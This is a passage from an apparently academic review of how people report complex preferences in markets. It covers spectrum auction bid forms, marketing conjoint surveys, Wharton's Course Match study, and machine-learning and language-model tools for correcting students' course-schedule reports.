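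The nested form's low accuracy with separable and complementary preferences is therefore an imperfect guide to how the Chinese form performs. The lexicographic result applies better to the Chinese form, since both forms can express lexicographic preferences exactly. But the laboratory form replaced a list of only 27 lines, while Chinese applicants choose among hundreds of combinations of college and major. Listing them all would be far more work, so a short form could save applicants much more effort than it saved in the laboratory.

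### A compact form that worked

An experiment with auctions for radio spectrum produced the opposite result. In *Spectrum Auction Design*, Bichler, Goeree and colleagues (2014) had groups of four bidders compete for 24 licences, six in each of four frequency bands. Licences in the same band were worth more together. If one licence was worth 100 alone, two were worth 320 and three 450. Licences in different bands didn't affect each other's value.

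In some auctions, bidders could bid on any of the 2,400 possible packages but could win at most one bid. Other auctions used a compact form that allowed bids only for two, four or six licences within a band. This left 12 possible bids, three in each of the four bands. Bidders could win one bid in each band, and the computer added up the bids across bands.

| Sealed-bid auctions | Compact form | All packages |
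|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, winners pay what they bid | 94.33% | 88.56% |
| Efficiency, winners may pay less than they bid | 97.21% | 91.76% |

Efficiency here is the total value the auction achieved as a share of the highest possible total value. In a regression that also included auctions with rising prices, allowing bids on all packages lowered efficiency by 7.3 percentage points. The payment rule and the choice between sealed bids and rising prices had no significant effect.

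Bidders in the sealed-bid auctions had 20 to 25 minutes and a spreadsheet that listed the value of every package. When they could bid on all 2,400 packages, they bid on only about 58 (2.42%). The computer treated a package as worth zero to any bidder who hadn't bid on it, so it often couldn't find a good combination of bids, and some licences went unsold. Bidders in real auctions also leave out most packages. In the British auction of 2013, they made between 8 and 62 package bids in the final round, out of 750 possible.

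The longer form was therefore expressive only in theory, because nobody could fill in 2,400 lines in the time available. Filling in 27 lines in eight minutes is demanding but possible. A compact form helps much more when people would otherwise leave a longer form almost empty.

The compact form also suited the bidders' values. The experimenters had ruled out any interaction between bands, so bids could be added up across them. Bichler and colleagues say that bidders and designers usually know which licences go well together, so the designer of a real spectrum auction can build a form around that. They don't recommend the same form for every auction, and they accept that real bands may interact. A university admissions office knows much less about how its applicants' preferences are structured, because some may put the university first while others care most about the field or the cost.

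Bids are also amounts of money, so they show how much better one package is than another. The weights form fails with separable preferences because ranks give only the order.

Finally, an auction can work well even if the bids are false. When winners of the sealed-bid auctions paid what they had bid, 99% of bids on the compact form were below the bidder's true value and none were exactly truthful, yet efficiency was still 94%. If everyone bids about 10% too little, the same people still make the highest bids. But a student who moves C to the bottom of her list changes the order, and the computer cannot recover the true one.

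### Stated weights in marketing research

Market researchers also have to choose between long and short forms. In conjoint measurement, people typically rank or rate whole products, such as cameras with a given price, resolution and zoom, and the researchers work out from the answers how much each attribute matters. In the shorter self-explicated approach, people rate the levels of each attribute and state directly how important the attribute is.

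*A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches* (Sattler and Hensel-Börner, 2007) reports that empirical studies have often failed to find that people's judgments of whole products predict their choices better than their separate ratings of each attribute. It questions whether conjoint measurement, which uses whole-product judgments, is worth the extra time and money where it isn't clearly better.

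A more careful version of the short form can do better than the alternatives. In *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences*, Srinivasan and Netzer (2007) used a few paired comparisons to estimate how important each of 12 digital camera attributes was to people. Their method correctly predicted people's top choices 35% to 52% more often than two conjoint methods and the traditional self-explicated approach.

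These results are consistent with the evidence that people state weights badly. A prediction of someone's favourite camera can be right even if many of the weights behind it are wrong. People also make mistakes when they judge whole products with 12 attributes, so the two methods can predict equally well because both are inaccurate.

The marketing form also collects more information than the weights form. People rate each level, so they can show that C is slightly better than A and that A is much better than B. Students could express every separable ranking of the 27 seats on a form that added up nine such scores.

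The largest difference is that the people in these studies weren't competing for anything. Someone who tells a researcher which camera she likes has no reason to wonder whether other people want it too, so she is in much the same position as the accuracy-only students. Her answers can show whether a short form helps people describe what they want, but not whether they would fill it in the same way if their answers determined which university they went to.

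## How accurately do people report real preferences with complementarities?

Students at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, need a whole schedule of courses, and the value of one course may depend on the others. *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016) tested a form that lets students report such interactions. The students used the form to describe their own tastes, not a formula. Wharton was considering replacing its course auction with a mechanism that needed fairly accurate reports to work.

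### Values for courses and adjustments for pairs

In eight laboratory sessions in late 2011, 132 MBA students chose among 25 real courses for the coming term. These courses made about 50,000 possible schedules, too many to rank one by one, so students gave each course they wanted a value from 1 to 100. Courses left blank counted as 0. Students could also enter a bonus or penalty, called an adjustment, for any of the 300 pairs of courses. A schedule's score was the sum of its course values and any adjustments that applied.

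Suppose a student values two accounting courses at 50 and 41 but wants only one of them. She can enter a penalty of 41 for taking both, which makes the pair worth 50, the same as the first course alone. If two courses build on each other, she can enter a bonus instead. If she enters no adjustments, the computer treats her preferences as additive.

The form can't express interactions that appear only among three or more courses, and some other interactions take a lot of work to enter. A student who wants at most one of ten similar courses has to enter a penalty for each of the 45 pairs. The Wharton committee considered allowing adjustments for any set of courses, which would have made the form fully expressive, but decided this was too complicated.

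Students had ten minutes to fill in the form. At any time they could see the ten schedules the computer currently ranked highest for them, and change their values if the list looked wrong.

The mechanism, which Budish had proposed in 2011, is called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. It gives all students almost the same budget of artificial money and sets course prices so that demand roughly matches the number of places. Each student then gets the schedule that scores highest on her form among those she can afford. The mechanism isn't exactly strategy-proof, because a student's report could in principle shift the prices in her favour. Such manipulations are very hard to find, so the instructions told students to report truthfully. Even so, some students said afterwards that they had needed to think strategically, so strategic reporting may explain some of the errors.

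### Should researchers assign preferences or use real ones?

Most matching experiments, like Hakimov and Khanna's, use induced preferences, which the researchers assign. Budish and Kessler argue that this method can't show how accurately people report real preferences. If students receive their values in the same format as the reporting form, they only have to copy them. If they receive them in a different format, the experiment tests whether they can convert one invented format into another.

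*Can Agents “Report Their Types”?*, an earlier version of the paper, compares reporting preferences to translation. Suppose people think of their preferences in English but have to fill out the form in Latin. An experiment that gives them preferences in Greek tests whether they can translate Greek into Latin, which reveals little about how well they translate from English.

The objection applies to Hakimov and Khanna's formulas, but the formulas let them compare preference domains for the same student, which Budish and Kessler could not do.

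*Non-induced preferences in matching experiments* (Kühn, Duman and colleagues, 2025) compared induced preferences with participants' own under three school-choice mechanisms: immediate acceptance, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. Inducing preferences systematically affected how truthfully participants reported them and how well they understood the mechanism. The rates of misreporting in Wuhan may therefore not apply to people with real preferences, even under the same mechanism.

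### How often did the reports contradict direct choices?

Since Budish and Kessler didn't know the students' true preferences, they asked for them in a simpler way. After the allocation, each student saw up to 19 pairs of complete schedules. For each pair, she chose one and said whether she preferred it slightly, clearly or strongly. Some pairs compared her schedule with a classmate's. Others compared it with the schedule she would have received if her budget had been 10% or 30% larger or smaller.

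Budish and Kessler treated these choices as the truth. They counted a contradiction whenever the form gave a higher score to the schedule that the student had rejected. This happened in 15.59% of 1,661 comparisons by 126 students. The rates for each strength of preference follow from their published totals:

| The student's preference | Comparisons | Contradicted by her form |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 735 | 8% |
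| Clear | 665 | 17% |
| Slight | 261 | 33% |

About three quarters of the students had at least one contradiction, but most contradictions were small. In the typical case, the rejected schedule scored 38 points higher on the form, or about 13% of its total. Contradictions of more than 100 points made up only 2.4% of all comparisons.

Some of the contradictions may come from mistakes in the direct choices rather than on the form. Students compared their schedules from the new mechanism and the old auction at the start and again at the end. Of the 115 students whose two schedules differed, 17 (15%) gave different answers the second time. If each answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, that chance would be about 8%. If all the direct choices were this unreliable, the form would be wrong in about 9% of comparisons rather than 16%.

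That is a rough estimate, because students couldn't say that they were indifferent and other pairs may have been easier to compare. Students' answers also didn't affect their pay or their courses, because Wharton wouldn't let the experiment change real schedules and the only payment was two $250 prizes per session, awarded at random. Students might have been more careful with the form and the choices if more had been at stake.

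The 16% is close to the error rates of Hakimov and Khanna's accuracy-only students, who put 13% of pairs in the wrong order with separable preferences and 17% with complementary ones. The match doesn't mean much, because the Wuhan figures cover all pairs of seats, while Budish and Kessler mostly chose schedules that the student was likely to find attractive.

### Why were intensities harder to report than order?

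Suppose one schedule contains a student's first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth favourite courses, and another contains her second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth. Without adjustments, the first schedule scores higher whatever values she gave the courses, as long as she ordered them correctly. Now compare a schedule containing her first, second, eighth, ninth and tenth favourites with one containing her third to seventh. Ranking these two requires knowing how much more she likes her top two courses than the rest.

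Contradictions were 21 percentage points more likely in the 369 comparisons that required such intensities. Given the overall rate, this implies that the form was wrong in about 11% of the comparisons where order was enough and about 32% of those where it wasn't. Some of the comparisons that required intensities were closer, but the difference was still 15 points after Budish and Kessler controlled for the gap between the scores.

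The same problem makes separable preferences harder than lexicographic ones in the laboratory. Even a student who sees no interactions between courses has to decide whether two excellent courses make up for three mediocre ones. Wharton's students had trouble with such trade-offs even though nobody asked them to use a formula.

### Did students report their complementarities accurately?

The students entered an average of 1.08 adjustments each, about half of them bonuses and half penalties. The median student entered none. As a result, only 87 of the 1,661 comparisons included a schedule to which an adjustment applied.

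Contradictions were 4.3 percentage points less likely in those 87 comparisons than in the others, but the difference was not significant. The margin of error runs from about 11 points less likely to about 3 points more likely. So there is no sign that adjustments made the reports less accurate, and a large loss of accuracy is unlikely.

We can't conclude that people report complementarities accurately. Students decided which adjustments to enter, and they may have entered only the most obvious ones, such as a penalty for two courses on the same subject. If a student left out an interaction, any error this caused is counted among the other 1,574, which makes accuracy in the 87 comparisons look higher. An adjustment could also apply to a schedule without affecting which of the two schedules scored higher, so a correct ranking doesn't show that the student chose the right size for the adjustment.

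The small number of adjustments has at least two possible explanations. Most students may have had nearly additive preferences over these 25 courses, or they may have noticed interactions but not had the time or patience to enter them. We can't tell which is right from the data, because nobody measured the students' complementarities separately.

There is some evidence of interactions missing from the reports. The Wharton committee suggested two features of a schedule that students might value:

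- **Balance.** The student has at least one class on each day from Monday to Thursday.
- **Compactness.** On each day with classes, she has at most one gap of an hour and a half.

Balance and compactness both depend on the schedule as a whole, and students could not report them on the form. In 241 comparisons, the schedule with the lower score had one of these features and the other schedule lacked it. Contradictions were 6 percentage points more likely in these cases, a marginally significant difference. Balance seems to account for most of this difference. Balance alone made contradictions 15 percentage points more likely, which was clearly significant, while the effect of compactness was small and not significant. But the balance result involves only 15 contradictions, so it is weak evidence about how much students care about such features.

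### What did the mistakes cost?

Students had also built a schedule with Wharton's existing auction, in which they bid artificial money for courses. Budish and Kessler compared the two mechanisms twice, once using the students' direct choices between schedules and once using the scores from their forms. They also counted cases of envy, in which a student preferred a classmate's schedule to her own.

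| Number of students who | By direct choices | By scores on the form |
|---|---|---|
| preferred their schedule from the new mechanism | 56 | 79 |
| preferred their schedule from the auction | 42 | 35 |
| had less envy under the new mechanism | 40 | 35 |
| had less envy under the auction | 23 | 4 |

If the forms had been perfectly accurate, the new mechanism would have beaten the auction by 44 students. In the direct choices it won by only 14, which is marginally significant at best. The result was stronger by session, with a majority favouring the new mechanism in six of the eight sessions and a tie in the other two. Budish and Kessler conclude that students reported accurately enough for the new mechanism to beat the auction, but that reporting mistakes removed much of its advantage.

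The 44 is an upper limit. The new mechanism gives each student the highest-scoring schedule she can afford, so if she accidentally overvalues a course on her form, she is more likely to get that course, and the error is counted as a benefit. The auction doesn't use her form, so such errors inflate its results less.

Wharton adopted the mechanism in autumn 2013 under the name Course Match. It kept the same form but trained students extensively, especially on how to express the intensity of their preferences, and let them see many more than their top ten schedules.

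Between the last year of the auction and the first year of Course Match, the share of students who were satisfied with their schedules rose from 45% to 64%, and the share who thought the system allocated classes fairly rose from 28% to 65%. In the auction's last autumn, 32% of students got none of the 20 most popular courses and 5% got three or more. Under Course Match, the figures were 13% and 0%.

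These figures compare different groups of students, and the training and the new mechanism were introduced at the same time. They suggest that Course Match was an improvement, but they don't measure how accurately students reported their preferences. Budish also has a financial interest in the system because he owns part of the company Wharton set up in 2017 to take over the software.

### Couples who rank pairs of jobs

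People can rank bundles directly when each contains only two items. Doctors who are a couple can do this in the American residency match. Each submits a list of programmes, and the clearinghouse combines the lists line by line. The first lines give the couple's favourite pair of jobs, and the second lines give their next favourite. Budish and Kessler mention Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson's 1999 description of how they adapted the matching algorithm to handle couples.

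Suppose one partner prefers Boston and the other prefers Chicago, but both care most about living in the same city. If they submitted separate lists, they would have to guess in which city they were more likely to both get jobs. On a joint list, they can rank two jobs in Boston first, two jobs in Chicago second, and pairs of jobs in different cities last, without having to quantify how much they value living together.

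The drawback is the length of the list. Two doctors who would each consider 20 programmes have 20 × 20 = 400 pairs to rank, but the clearinghouse allows only 300 lines. They also have to agree on an order. The match can't detect mistakes in their list because it has no separate record of their preferences.

### Generating a ranking from a few answers

If people's complementarities follow a similar pattern, the form for reporting preferences can include that pattern. Bichler, Merting and Uzunoglu (2018), in *Assigning Course Schedules*, did this in a field test with students at the Technical University of Munich. The university had to assign 1,439 students to small tutorial groups in summer 2017 and 1,778 the following winter. That winter, a computer science student could choose among more than 700,000 combinations of groups.

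Most students cared about when the groups met, because they wanted to avoid long gaps and extra trips to the university. On a form, they entered when they were available, how long they wanted their breaks to be, and how much they liked each day on a scale from 1 to 5. The computer then ranked the possible schedules, giving higher scores to those with few days on campus, short gaps and a lunch break of about an hour. Students saw the top 30, which they could accept, reorder or replace by changing their answers.

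Bichler and colleagues argue that Wharton's form would not have worked in Munich. They looked for course values and pair adjustments that would reproduce rankings of 4,000 to 12,000 schedules, but never found any. However, the rankings came mostly from their own scoring rule, so the result shows that the rule is too complicated for Wharton's form. The students' actual preferences may have been simpler.

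Only 169 of 1,736 students answered a survey after the winter term. About two thirds of them said they had been able to express their preferences well, while 19% disagreed. About 63% preferred the new system to the old rule of first come, first served. Most respondents were therefore fairly happy with the form. But nobody checked the computer's rankings against direct choices, as Budish and Kessler did in their study, so we don't know how often it ranked two schedules in the wrong order.

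Other designers have left bundles out altogether. The survey in *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025), which drew 700 usable responses from real students, asked only about individual courses to avoid overloading them. This makes the form easier to fill in, but any complementarities have to come from the researchers' assumptions.

### Correcting a report with a few questions

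Budish and Kessler used direct choices between schedules to find errors after the allocation. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, propose using such choices before the allocation to correct the errors. A student fills in Wharton's form, and a machine-learning model uses it to predict how much she would value every schedule. She then chooses between two schedules with high predicted values, and the model updates its predictions based on her choice. She can repeat this as often as she likes.

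In an example from the paper, a student can take two of four courses, which are truly worth 85, 70, 50 and 40 to her. She can afford any two except the first two together, so her best schedule is the first and third, worth 135. On the form, she mistakenly reports their values as 75, 77, 42 and 45. If the computer asked her no questions, it would buy her the second and fourth, which are worth only 110.

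The computer shows her two schedules, one with the second and fourth courses and one with the first and fourth. She chooses the first and fourth, so the model raises the value it assigns to the first course and lowers the value it assigns to the second. One more comparison, between the third course and the fourth, is enough to find her best schedule.

The researchers tested the method on simulated students and set up the simulation to match the number and size of the errors at Wharton. The table shows the value of the schedules as a percentage of the average value students would get if the computer knew their preferences perfectly.

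| Information available to the computer | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Complete true preferences | 100.0 | 73.1 |
| Wharton's form, no mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |
| Wharton's form, with mistakes | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| Form with mistakes, plus 10 questions | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| Form with mistakes, plus 20 questions | 90.2 | 55.1 |

In the simulation, the average student loses about one point because the form can't express larger interactions, and almost 20 points because of mistakes in filling it in. Twenty questions recover more than half of that loss. The choice of questions matters a great deal, because ten questions about random schedules raise the average by less than one point.

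The size of the loss depends on two assumptions that Budish and Kessler's data can't confirm. Wharton's students valued only about half of the 25 courses, and the simulation treats the blanks as courses that students forgot to value, but some students may have left courses blank because they didn't want them. The simulation also assumes that students forget almost half of their adjustments, although nobody knows how many the real students had in mind.

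The questions help almost as much without complementarities. In simulations by Soumalias and colleagues, ten questions improved the average schedule by 9.0% when students had additive preferences, compared with 10.5% when courses interacted. The method therefore seems to work mainly by correcting the values of individual courses.

The simulated students also answered every question correctly in the main test. Real students would make some mistakes, as the 15% who reversed their choice at Wharton suggest. Tests of similar methods for spectrum auctions, such as the one by Weissteiner and colleagues, used simulated bidders too.

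### Describing preferences in words

A student may find it easier to write "I don't want two courses on the same topic" than to enter 45 penalties. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, let her write one description of what she wants. A language model then reads it and, on her behalf, picks the schedule she would prefer from each of about 300 pairs.

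This raised the value of the average schedule by 19.3% over Wharton's form alone, compared with 14.2% when simulated students answered 20 questions themselves. About three quarters of the students got a better schedule, and the rest got a worse one. The language model chose the right schedule in about 72% of questions. When the researchers didn't make it go through the student's preferences, complements and substitutes step by step, it was right only 60% of the time and the improvement was no longer significant.

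Both the students and their descriptions were simulated. A second language model received a complete list of a student's values, including her complements and substitutes, and turned it into a paragraph. Real students would have to think of these interactions themselves, and the median student at Wharton entered none. They might mention more of them in writing, but this experiment didn't test that. The courses also had unlimited places, so the students never competed for them.

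The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that is now far behind the best. In a short trial with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, accuracy rose above 80%, but the researchers stopped because of the cost. Newer and cheaper models should make fewer mistakes in reading a description, but they still can't infer a preference that the student neither stated nor implied.

Accuracy matters because an inaccurate assistant can leave students worse off. In a separate test with simulated answers, students' schedules were 18% more valuable than those from the form alone when 65% of the answers were right, 4% more valuable when 60% were right, and 14% less valuable when 55% were right.

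More recent work again uses data from people, though not for allocating courses. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) compares a language model's choices with people's rankings. The model picks from a large set of options, such as headphones or nearly 5,000 possible schedules, using a written description of what the person wants. Only one person is choosing, so she has no reason to misreport.

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Curriculum-Based Course Timetabling with Continuity Across Semesters* (2026) surveyed 91 students and 60 lecturers about what makes a good timetable. Respondents scored several goals and then chose between concrete examples in which those goals conflicted. If a person's choice contradicted her scores, the researchers dropped her scores for the goals involved. A rule like that would have discarded part of most students' reports at Wharton, where three quarters of students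 had at least one contradiction. Asking students which answer they meant would keep more information.
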